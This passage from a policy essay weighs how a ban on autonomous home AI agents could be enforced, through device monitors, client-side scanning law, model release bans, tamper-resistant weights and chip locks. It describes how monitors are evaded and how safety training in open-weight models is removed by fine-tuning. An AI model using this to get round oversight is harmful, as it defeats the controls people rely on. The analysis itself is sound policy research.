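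Strong defences make cheating more expensive. Cheats cost from about $10 to $240 a month, and games with stronger defences tended to have more expensive cheats (a correlation of 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect match). Their cheats also tended to work for less time (a correlation of −0.765). With only 11 games, these figures are less precise than they look, but the pattern makes sense because a stronger defence takes more work to beat.

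Collins and colleagues estimate that 30,000 to 174,000 people still buy cheats each month, based on traffic to 80 sites and how often visitors to online shops typically buy something. In the later test release of Battlefield 6, the anti-cheat system blocked more than 330,000 players, according to GamesRadar's *As Battlefield 6 cheats already infest the open beta*, but some paid cheats continued to work.

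This is partly encouraging for an autonomy ban. If it cost $100 a month to hide an agent, most people who wanted a tidier inbox wouldn't bother. But game companies have advantages that a government would lack. They know which program they are protecting, and a player has to connect to their servers, where they can ban her. Cheat sellers also need cheats that work on an unmodified copy of Windows, because few customers would alter their operating system to win a game. Someone with a local agent doesn't need a company's permission to run it and can choose her own operating system. An agent that does useful work may also be worth more to her than a cheat is to a player.

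### Reporting and judging the evidence

Finally, the monitor would have to send the authorities the device's identity, the time, the relevant records and the proof that no one has tampered with the monitor. An offline laptop can store its report and send it later. If no report arrives, the owner may have disabled the monitor, but the laptop may also be broken or unused. The authorities would have to decide how long a device can go without reporting before someone investigates.

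Someone would also have to judge the reports, because the line between a script and an agent is unclear and many reports would be wrong. Banned agents may be rare, and if so, even an accurate detector would flag mostly innocent people. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that there are 1 billion monitored PCs and 1 in 10,000 runs a banned agent. That makes 100,000 offenders. If the monitor detects 99% of them, it produces 99,000 correct reports. If it also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other 999.9 million PCs, it produces 999,900 false reports. Of nearly 1.1 million reports, only 9% are correct. In general:

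> share of reports that are correct = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of PCs that run a banned agent, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Correct reports | False reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,000 | 999,900 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 PCs runs a banned agent | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1% |
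| 1 in 1,000 does | 990,000 | 999,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 does | 9,900,000 | 990,000 | 91% |
| Monitor detects only 50% of them | 50,000 | 999,900 | 5% |
| False alarm rate is 1% | 99,000 | 9,999,000 | 1% |
| False alarm rate is 0.01% | 99,000 | 99,990 | 50% |
| False alarm rate is 0.001% | 99,000 | 9,999 | 91% |

The detection rate matters much less here than the false alarm rate and the number of offenders. As more people obey the ban, a smaller share of reports will therefore be correct. If 1 in 100 people ran a banned agent, most reports would be correct, but there would be ten million offenders to deal with.

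A false alarm rate of 0.1% is also a demanding assumption. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, a tester would need about 3,000 independent trials on ordinary workloads without a false alarm. Canale and Soulis had nine ordinary workloads, and they say their test is too small to rank detectors. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was wrong 3% of the time overall. That figure includes errors of every kind, not just false alarms, but it indicates how far a good research system may be from the 0.1% assumed in the example.

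The example also covers only one round of checks. If the monitor checked every PC once a day and its errors fell at random, 31% of innocent owners would have at least one false alarm within a year, or about 306 million people. In reality the errors would cluster on certain users. A programmer whose scripts resemble an agent might trigger an alarm every night, while someone who only reads the news might never trigger one.

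A second check could greatly improve the results. Suppose reviewers examined the full record of actions and approvals for every flagged PC, confirmed 95% of the real offences and dismissed 99% of the false alarms. That would leave about 94,000 correct reports and 10,000 false ones, so 90% would be correct. But the reviewers would have to read the records of a million innocent people. At half an hour per report, reviewing 1.1 million reports would take about 550,000 hours, or roughly 340 people working full-time for a year. If the monitors produced that many reports every day, the authorities would need nearly 70,000 reviewers.

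### Devices that escape enrolment

The example assumes that every PC has a working monitor, but several kinds would be hard to enrol:

- Old PCs may lack the protected hardware that attestation needs or the telemetry that a monitor would read. Intel's mining detection, for instance, works only on its sixth generation of Core processors, from 2015, and later ones.
- Self-built machines have no single manufacturer that could install a monitor or register the finished computer. Shops sell the gaming cards that run the better local models as separate parts, so an owner can also add one to a PC that she registered as too weak to matter.
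- Open operating systems such as Linux let users inspect, change and rebuild the software, including any part that a monitor relies on. Many groups publish their own versions, and a government could not order all of them to include a monitor.
- Imported machines may arrive without the monitor if a person buys one abroad or orders it from a seller who ignores the rule. A country could check commercial shipments, but travellers carry laptops across borders every day.

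These groups may be small. According to a figure cited by Collins and colleagues, 96.94% of users on Steam, the largest PC game shop, ran Windows in 2023. Gamers aren't typical of all computer users, but if 3% of a billion PCs ran something else, that would still be 30 million machines. The government could require internet providers to block devices without a monitor. If providers could reliably recognise an unregistered PC behind a home router, this would stop it from clearing an inbox, but it could still sort photographs or rewrite a program offline.

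Most owners of such machines would not use them to run banned agents, but anyone who wanted to do so would have a reason to get one. Suppose that 5% of the billion PCs stayed outside the system and half of the 100,000 offenders used them. The monitor would then detect 49,500 offenders instead of 99,000, while the number of false alarms would fall only slightly, to about 950,000. The share of reports that were correct would drop from 9% to 5%.

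## What would compulsory monitoring of devices cost in privacy, security and law?

Compulsory monitoring software would miss many determined offenders, but it would run on everyone else's computer. The closest existing dispute is over client-side scanning, in which software checks content on a user's device before encryption hides it from outsiders. Governments have wanted it mainly to find images of child sexual abuse.

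### Apple's plan to scan photos

Online services have long compared uploaded photos with lists of known abuse images. They use perceptual hashes, codes that usually stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. In August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would do part of this work themselves:

1. The device would hash each photo on its way to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and compare it with a list. An image could be on the list only if child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it.
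2. The device would upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which held the result and a low-resolution copy. The owner could not tell whether the photo had matched.
3. Apple could open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account had 30 matches.
4. An Apple employee would look at the copies before anyone reported the account.

Outsiders soon extracted an early version of the hash function from Apple's software. Within 48 hours of the function's publication, others had made harmless pictures with the same hash as a chosen target. Someone could use such pictures to frame a person or flood Apple with false matches. Apple postponed the launch and later dropped the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023).

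Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted Apple to revive the plan. TidBITS's *Apple explains pullback from CSAM photo scanning* (2023) quotes his conclusion that the plan was "not practically possible to implement" without endangering users' security and privacy. He also warned that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to scan for other kinds. Apple had a commercial reason to say this, since it sells its products partly on privacy, but it was also rejecting a system its own engineers had built.

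### The argument of "Bugs in Our Pockets"

*Bugs in our Pockets*, by 14 security researchers (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), makes the fullest case against client-side scanning. Unlike antivirus software, which searches a device to protect its owner, a scanner works against the owner's interests. It can potentially reach everything on the device, including notes the owner never meant to send to anyone, whereas a server can check only what customers upload. Only a policy decision limits the scanner to one kind of file. The researchers conclude that scanning everyone without suspicion is bulk interception, even if software does it on millions of separate devices.

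They find scanning under a court order more compatible with privacy law. But they reject a scanner that sits dormant on every device until a judge activates it, because criminals and foreign governments could exploit it in the meantime. By their standard, police using warrants to enforce an autonomy ban would have to install the monitoring software on one suspect's machine, after a judge agrees.

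Monitoring individual offenders' PCs would be slow and expensive, which some consider an advantage. An American wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, so the police have to choose their targets carefully. If monitoring a PC cost as much, monitoring 100,000 offenders would cost $11.9 billion.

Some of their objections don't apply to scanning for agents. The public cannot check what a scanner for abuse images detects, because nobody can publish a list of the images for inspection. A government could publish its rules for recognising an agent, though this would also help people evade them.

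### The EU's child-abuse regulation

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for abuse material, even in end-to-end encrypted chats. Only the sender and recipient can read these chats, so a service would have to search them on its users' devices. Mondaq's *Chat Control*, named after the critics' term for the proposal, describes how this idea lost support. The European Parliament excluded encrypted chats in November 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping compulsory orders altogether.

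An interim EU law lets companies scan messages if they choose to, but excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. France objected to that exclusion. The Council of the EU (2026) adopted the law on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. It runs until 3 April 2028.

By late November, negotiators had also provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. They still disagreed about unencrypted messages. Parliament wanted to allow searches only of specific users and only with prior approval, while at least nine governments wanted to let companies search their services for known images, new images and grooming.

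On 1 December, a leak showed that Ireland, the Council's current chair, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted chats from the voluntary scheme. The German bar association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, the news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The final round of talks was due on 8 December.

More than 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they believe nobody can yet detect new abuse images or grooming with error rates below a few percent. The Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles lists of known abuse images, replies that matching images against such lists already works and protects privacy. It also argues that the problem is too large for searches limited to individual suspects.

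The foundation's reply is strongest for known images, where software has something definite to look for. After more than four years of negotiation, the EU still had not required anyone to scan private devices, even with that advantage and even though hardly anyone defends the crime.

### From matching files to following behaviour

A photo scanner can check each picture separately and then discard it, but a monitor would need a record of the whole night's activity to recognise an autonomous agent running overnight.

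Software that scans text is a closer comparison. Abelson and colleagues describe how Europol, the EU's police agency, searches messages for about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns. They argue that such a list would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers if it were used on everyone's phones. An agent detector would likewise flag many programmers because of their scripts. It would also collect more about each of them, since a record of approvals shows what a person was working on, when they were awake and often who they wrote to.

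### United States law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires warrants to rest on probable cause and to describe what the police may search. The government could not avoid these limits by making Apple or Microsoft run the monitor, because courts generally treat a company that searches on the government's orders as the government's agent.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal agents had carried out a search when they pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street to look for the heat of lamps used to grow marijuana. Such a search presumptively requires a warrant. The government argued that the device revealed nothing intimate, but the majority answered that all details inside a home are intimate. If measuring the warmth of a wall is a search, reading a computer's activity from inside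 the house almost certainly is too. The decision concerned technology that is not in general public use, and a monitor on every PC would eventually be common. Its use would probably still be a search, because the government would have put it on the owner's property to gather information.

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the data on an arrested person's phone, because a phone can hold the records of a whole life. Someone at home whom nobody suspects has more privacy than an arrested person, so a universal monitor would be harder to defend than the searches in *Riley*. The ruling also supports monitoring under a warrant, as long as the warrant is specific. A single warrant for every computer in the country would resemble the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment was written to abolish.

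The best precedent for monitoring every device is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The Illinois city had installed electricity meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. A federal appeals court held that collecting the data was a search, because the data could show when people were home and what they were doing. But the court found the search reasonable without a warrant, because the city's utility used the data to run the grid and not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access.

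A monitor for an autonomy ban would take far more detailed readings than a meter does, and its purpose would be to find people breaking the law. A court would be more likely to allow it if the reports went only to a safety agency that could order a user to stop an AI agent but could not punish the user or pass the data to the police. Even then, the court would have to accept a much deeper intrusion into privacy.

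Together, the cases do not rule out monitoring a suspect, but getting a warrant would be difficult. Police need evidence before they can look inside the device, and a fully local agent leaves almost none outside it. Lawful monitoring would therefore work best against people who had already drawn attention to themselves, for instance by attacking someone's server.

### EU law

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52(1), a law may limit these rights only if it respects their essence and is necessary and proportionate.

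The Court of Justice has applied this test mostly to data retention. A 2006 directive made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for every customer. The court struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), and in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) it ruled that member states could not impose general and indiscriminate retention of such data to fight crime. Those cases concerned records about messages, and the court was stricter about content in *Schrems* (2015), where it held that generalised access by authorities compromises the essence of the right to private life. If a monitor gave officials that kind of access to emails and commands, showing that it was useful would not be enough to justify it.

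The court allows exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it accepted the retention and automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data when a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The measure must be limited in time and open to review by a court or independent body. States may collect such data in real time only from people with a suspected link to terrorism, normally after prior review. In 2024 the court also let states require the retention of everyone's IP addresses to fight ordinary crime, provided nobody can use them to build a detailed picture of someone's life.

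A permanent monitor that looked for inbox agents would fit none of these exceptions. An emergency monitor might fit one if a government could show that local agents posed a grave enough threat and if the monitor recorded much less than content. Monitoring a named suspect, with a judge's approval and a time limit, is much easier to reconcile with the Charter.

### One privileged program on every device

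A monitor that the owner cannot switch off needs deep access to the operating system, so its bugs can be very damaging. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs in the Windows kernel, sent out a routine update with new attack patterns to look for. The update used 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the permitted range and crashed Windows.

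CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. According to Microsoft, about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Many could not restart normally, so technicians had to delete the file from each one individually. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

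A faulty update to a monitor on a billion PCs could crash nearly 120 times as many machines, most of them belonging to people without a technician. Sending each update to a small group first would greatly reduce the danger, as would using several different monitors. Moving the software out of the kernel would also help, but experience with online games suggests that owners could then defeat it more easily.

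That failure was an accident, but criminals or a foreign intelligence service could take over a national monitor's update server and install anything on every enrolled device. French and Dutch police used this method against Encrochat, a messaging service popular with drug dealers, by sending out an altered version of the app through its trusted update server.

An abusive partner with access to the monitor's records could also follow everything his victim did on her laptop. If an attacker secretly installed an agent on someone's PC, as happened to users of Cline, the monitor would report the victim.

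### Other uses for the same system

China provides an early example of a government widening a scanner's purpose. In 2009 it ordered PC makers to supply a program called Green Dam with every computer sold in the country. Officials presented it as a pornography filter, but Abelson and colleagues note that it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them. A flaw in the program let any website a user visited take control of her PC. After protests, the government dropped the requirement for home computers.

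Not every such system expands. Scanners and photocopiers have long contained software that stops people from copying banknotes, which Abelson and colleagues mention as an example of a narrow purpose. An agent monitor would be easier to expand, because it would already record files, commands and messages, while the banknote software recognises only one kind of image. A later government that wanted to find out who wrote anonymous leaflets would only have to change what the monitor reported.

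### Bostrom's case for near-universal surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest argument for accepting such harms. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

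His main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but physics might have allowed anyone to make one from common materials in a kitchen. Some people would want to use it, whatever happened to them. If only one person in ten million did, that would be 800 people worldwide. Punishing them afterwards would be useless, and the threat of punishment wouldn't deter those who didn't care whether they survived.

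Bostrom argues that a civilisation in this position would need the ability to stop nearly every attempt in advance. As an illustration, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the tags continuously, and human officers check anything that looks suspicious. He recognises that merely building such a system creates a risk of entrenched tyranny. He claims only that surveillance might be the lesser evil if the alternative is near-certain devastation.

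Bostrom accepts the objections about privacy and abuse but weighs them against something worse, so they don't refute his argument. But his conditions are demanding: a single person has to be able to cause a catastrophe, surveillance has to prevent almost all attempts, and less drastic measures have to be inadequate. Leaving aside how much harm a local agent could do, a device monitor has trouble meeting the second condition. In the earlier example, where half of the offenders used unmonitored machines, it missed 50,500 out of 100,000. That would be hopeless against easy nukes. The monitor might still deter enough people from ordinary offences to be useful, but Bostrom's reason for accepting universal surveillance doesn't apply to those offences.

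His argument also suggests that monitoring PCs would not be enough, because someone willing to destroy a city would also be willing to build an unregistered computer. The authorities would therefore have to monitor people and places too.

### Reports of only yes or no

Bostrom suggests reducing the risk of abuse by requiring several independent parties to approve a system's use and showing officials only the information they need. Apple's plan, described in its *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary*, was a practical attempt at something similar. It relied on two main techniques. Apple could use private set intersection to check photos against the list without learning anything about those that didn't match, and threshold secret sharing prevented it from opening any voucher until there were enough matches.

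The second technique splits a key into pieces. To require two pieces, the designer can make the key the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, then put a different point from the line in each voucher. One point doesn't reveal the key, because countless lines pass through it, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the designer uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine. The cryptographer Bellare concluded in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, that photos outside the database would remain invisible to the system.

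A threshold also removes random errors. If each innocent photo had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a library of 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average, and the chance of reaching a threshold of 30 matches would be practically zero.

To enforce an autonomy ban, the device could store its records locally and send only a daily answer on whether an agent had acted without approval. Attestation could show that the approved program had produced the answer. Officials would then not see most people's correspondence, which is an improvement over a monitor that uploads everything.

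This design works less well for agents than for photos, though. A programmer whose script set off a false alarm every night would reach a threshold of 30 within a month. The design also leaves the same privileged program on every device, with the same risk of crashes and break-ins. A government could also use an update to change the yes-or-no question the program answers, for example to whether the person has written about a strike.

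American law might be more permissive of such a report. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because it revealed only the presence of something illegal. But in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it held that bringing a drug dog to the porch of a house was a search, and a monitor would be inside the house. For the reasoning in *Caballes* to apply, the monitor would also have to be accurate enough to reveal only offences.

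Someone would eventually have to check the positive answers by opening the records. A "yes" could be grounds for requesting a warrant, with a judge deciding each case. But if only 9% of positive answers were correct, as in the earlier example, a "yes" would probably not amount to probable cause. A warrant would be easier to justify if the monitor raised far fewer false alarms.

The monitor could also report only to the owner. Abelson and colleagues mention scanners that warn the user instead of telling the authorities. Such a warning would help people who don't know that an agent is running on their PC, and it would intrude little on their privacy if the records stay on the device. Someone who started the agent on purpose could ignore the warning.

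## Could limits on model releases, chips or operating systems do the job instead?

A local agent needs a capable model, a chip that can run it, and an operating system that lets it act on files and other programs. A government could restrict any of these without monitoring what people do on their computers. But such restrictions would affect lawful and banned uses alike, so preventing the banned uses would mean preventing some lawful ones too.

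For models that run on a company's servers, most of the tools for enforcing a ban already exist. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to govern AI while people are using it, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen rely on something these companies already offer, such as identifying account holders, checking an agent's tool requests against a policy, or suspending a customer. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second rater agreed with five of the seven sampled.

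Ansari treats consumer hardware as a gap in the survey's coverage, because a model running there has "no shared monitoring substrate at all". Part of the reason is that the device's owner controls both the model's weights and the program around it. The owner can therefore remove safeguards that the developer trained into the weights, as well as checks in the program. A provider's own limits would still apply after both changes, but a model run at home has no provider. Ansari's fallback for this case is to govern the chips.

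### Forbidding the release of capable weights

A release ban would forbid developers from publishing the weights of models above some capability level and order sites such as Hugging Face to delete their copies. Developers could still sell access to their models from their own servers, where they could enforce an autonomy ban. This could work well for new models, because only companies with large training budgets make the best ones. Several leading American companies already keep the weights of their strongest models secret, though no law requires it.

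The record is much worse for weights that are already public. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not get the copies back. Alibaba set no such limit on Qwen3.8-27B. It let anyone download the model, which fits on a cheap memory stick at 4 bits per weight.

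In the opinion piece *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger argues that nothing effectively restricts the spread of published weights, and that every attempt to suppress file-sharing has failed. That is probably right about determined users but too strong about everyone else. Many people now install a local model with one command, and some of them would give up if they had to search for a trustworthy copy. People who already run agents would keep the files they have.

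A release ban also has to define which weights are capable. Training compute is the obvious measure, but small models use little of it. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training a 27B model on that much text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, though above the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Developers can also pass on some of a large model's abilities with much less compute by distilling it, which means training a small model on its outputs. A ban aimed at home agents would therefore need a low compute threshold or a test of what each model can do.

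### Would governments agree to it?

The American government has moved away from limiting model releases. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised a supportive environment for open models. An earlier rule would have controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

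The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine providers that don't comply. A company can recall a hosted model by switching it off, but if it has published the weights, it can only stop offering new downloads.

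Aguirre would be stricter. In a note to the chapter "How to not build AGI" in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that open-weight models should get no exemption from safety criteria, and that regulators should assume users will remove any safeguard they can. He doesn't propose a general ban on publishing weights, but many capable open models would presumably not be permitted for release under his tiers.

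China matters most here because its companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council promised to support open-source AI communities, and Chinese companies were still publishing weights in 2026, including those of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. If only the United States and the EU banned releases, their citizens could download Chinese models from servers abroad. A government could block those servers, but one person with a VPN could download a model and share it with others.

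### How much a release ban would stop

A ban on model releases would stop almost no local agent use on the day it took effect. Over time, it would hold home agents near the level of the last models released. Laptop-sized models have improved quickly, so that could eventually make a large difference. The ban would do little about agents that clear inboxes, because existing models can probably do that already.

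Home users could also keep improving the models they have by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning a 27B model on a billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. A gaming card that sustained 80 trillion operations a second would finish in a little over three weeks. MIRI's draft requires reporting only for training runs at least about 60 times larger than this. One person's improved version could then spread as easily as the original.

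### Weights that resist modification

Developers might instead publish models that refuse to do certain things, and make those refusals hard to remove. Ordinary safeguards are easy to remove. In a test that the Financial Times reported in May 2026, testers removed the safeguards from open-weight models within minutes.

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried to make safeguards last by simulating an attacker during training. Their method repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack works less well. In their tests, the safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps or more. Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the attack, such as different training settings, could defeat this defence and a similar one.

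O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, instead of suppressing the knowledge after training. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such texts, far more than earlier defences had withstood. But the models could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt, and a search tool can put it there automatically.

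Filtering works best for a narrow subject that most users don't need, but agents rely on abilities that are useful for many other tasks. To clear an inbox, a model has to follow instructions, keep track of what has happened, and output the name of a tool. Removing those abilities would also make the model much less useful on Monday, when it only lists the newsletters. A developer could train the model to refuse tool requests, but the controlling program could prompt it with "which message should go next?" and convert the answer into a deletion.

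A model also cannot verify that anyone is approving its actions. It could require proof of approval before each step, but that proof would arrive as text from a program the owner controls, and she could write the program to supply it every time.

### Limits on memory and speed

A government could limit the devices that run models instead of the models themselves. The most direct way is to cap the memory in new consumer devices. The cap would apply to all the memory that a device's processors can use. The next table assumes 4 bits per weight and leaves a quarter of the memory free for the cache and other software.

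| Cap on memory | Largest model that fits | Products it would take off the market |
|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 36B | The largest gaming cards; laptops with 32 GB |
| 12 GB | 18B | Laptops and gaming cards with 16 GB |
| 8 GB | 12B | Most new laptops; high-end phones |
| 4 GB | 6B | Almost every new phone and PC |

The 24-gigabyte cap would still allow Qwen3.8-27B. A cap low enough to exclude it would also exclude a large share of ordinary laptops, which need the memory for web browsers and photo editing. A contributor to MIRI's draft treaty made a similar distinction in an online discussion, saying that it would be "not so bad" to ban the best consumer graphics cards, but very costly or even impossible to ban consumer laptops.

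A ban on only the best graphics cards would leave many personal computers able to run models. A desktop PC without one typically reads its main memory at about 90 gigabytes a second, which allows at most just under 7 tokens a second from a dense 27-billion-parameter model, or 60 from a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. The ban would also miss laptops with plenty of unified memory. If the law capped each card separately, owners could put several permitted cards in one PC, as some already do.

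A limit on chip speed has a different problem, because an agent working overnight needs very little speed. Suppose the inbox agent reads fifty messages of 500 tokens each and outputs 200 tokens for each of its 36 actions, for a total of 32,200 tokens. If the program caches earlier results, a 27B model needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations for the job, or 60 billion operations a second over eight hours. Apple rates the AI processor in its M4 chip at more than 600 times that speed. A limit low enough to stop the agent would make a modern laptop as slow as a computer from decades ago.

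### Aguirre's limits on computing rate

Aguirre proposes hardware-enforced speed limits, but for systems far larger than personal devices. He would cap the rate of computation behind an AI system's outputs at 10²⁰ operations a second. In the example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, chips in a fast-linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second would also need regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor, which could be the chip's manufacturer or a public body, would receive readings from the hardware. If it withheld permission, the chips would stop running the model.

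Dunnmon and colleagues assume that an average AI-capable PC performs 150 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it would take about 6,700 linked PCs to reach the permission threshold and 670,000 to reach the cap. Aguirre says most buyers of consumer hardware would be largely unaffected. That makes his plan much easier to defend, but also means it would stop practically no local agents.

Aguirre acknowledges in his notes that this separation may not last. He cites a trend in which the price of a given level of computing performance falls about 30% a year. At that rate, a PC of constant price would get about 1.4 times as fast each year and reach 10¹⁸ operations a second in about 25 years. But Aguirre would let regulators lower his limits as algorithms improve, and he cites a second trend, from image recognition, in which the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.5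 each year. If regulators lowered the permission threshold at that pace, the same PC would reach it in about seven years. Aguirre expects the system to "catch" smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single graphics processors.

### Locks inside the chip

Manufacturers could build a lock into chips that limits only unlicensed use, rather than making every chip slower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty hardware governance mechanisms. Those ready now include checks on cloud customers' records, export controls and physical inspections, which apply to data centres or trade, not home PCs. Ansari says on-chip meters and off-switches still need research and development.

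Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which engineers spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disrupts logic the chip needs, unless it has received a new licence with a valid digital signature. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Making the blocks withstand an owner who can open the device is harder than fitting them on the chip.

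Another proposal would cut a graphics processor to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. That would ruin a training run, but it might not stop a home user who is willing to wait. An RTX 4090 normally generates at most 75 tokens a second. At 1% of that speed, it could still generate about 21,600 tokens in eight hours, three times as many as the inbox job needs.

Requiring a licence for all computation would also block games and video editing on unlicensed devices, so a government would need to license practically everybody. Licence checks would then reveal which devices were in use and when, bringing back some of the monitoring that chip controls were supposed to avoid. To leave ordinary software unaffected, the chip would have to detect language models and slow only those. Nvidia has tried something similar with cryptocurrency mining.

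### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia announced its response in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The new RTX 3060's driver (the software through which the operating system uses the card) would look for specific features of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half. Nvidia would sell miners a separate product.

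Before the RTX 3060 went on sale, AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) pointed out that miners had to hack only one driver to unlock every card. Nvidia replied that the lock also relied on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software, which was supposed to prevent anyone from removing it.

Within a month of the launch, Nvidia published a test driver that accidentally included internal code switching off the limiter in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* noted that copies were easy to find elsewhere. Nvidia could not fix the cards it had already sold. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), it changed new cards from mid-May so that they would not work with the leaked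 driver.

The improved lock held up better. Mining programs recovered up to 70% of full speed, and one used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency. It took until May 2022, about a year after Nvidia extended the lock to more of its cards, for the company NiceHash to release software that fully bypassed it on most models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose mining speed rose from 77 million guesses a second to at least 108 million. The software did not fully bypass a newer version of the lock, used on two models.

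By then the limiter was becoming unnecessary. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. A month later, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia's latest driver no longer contained the limiter, though the release notes didn't mention the removal. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed this with a test on a related currency.

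A willing manufacturer that controlled both the chip and the driver managed to slow Ethereum mining for about a year. Language models would be harder to slow. Ethereum mining used one fixed algorithm, which miners could not change without leaving the network. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, as do the AI features that sharpen the picture in games, so a limit on one could also slow the other. Developers can also rearrange a language model's calculations as they like, because no network has to accept the result.

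Slowing a program also hurts cryptocurrency miners more than it hurts people who use agents. Miners compete for the same coins and pay for electricity, so running at half speed can turn a profit into a loss. An agent running at half speed can still get through its user's inbox overnight.

### Replacing the devices people own

Even a perfect lock would apply only to new devices. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. That estimate is for data-centre chips, which companies replace quickly to stay competitive, while households have less reason to replace their devices quickly.

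If Americans replaced one in six of their 70 million AI-capable PCs each year, chosen at random, 28 million unlocked ones would still be in use five years after locked machines went on sale, and 11 million after ten years. The real numbers could be higher, because unlocked machines would become more valuable, giving people a reason to keep or resell them. The RTX 3090, Osman's example of a card that can run a capable agent, dates from 2020.

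Governments could shorten the wait by confiscating old devices or buying them back, but they would first have to find them. Meanwhile, if small models kept improving, the old devices would run better agents each year. Chip controls are therefore best suited to the same long-term aim as a release ban, which is to limit what future home agents can do, and only if manufacturers in every major country take part.

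### Rules for phone apps

An operating system controls what each program may do to the others. An agent that can read only its own files and press buttons only in its own app can't do much, whatever model it uses. Phones already work roughly like this.

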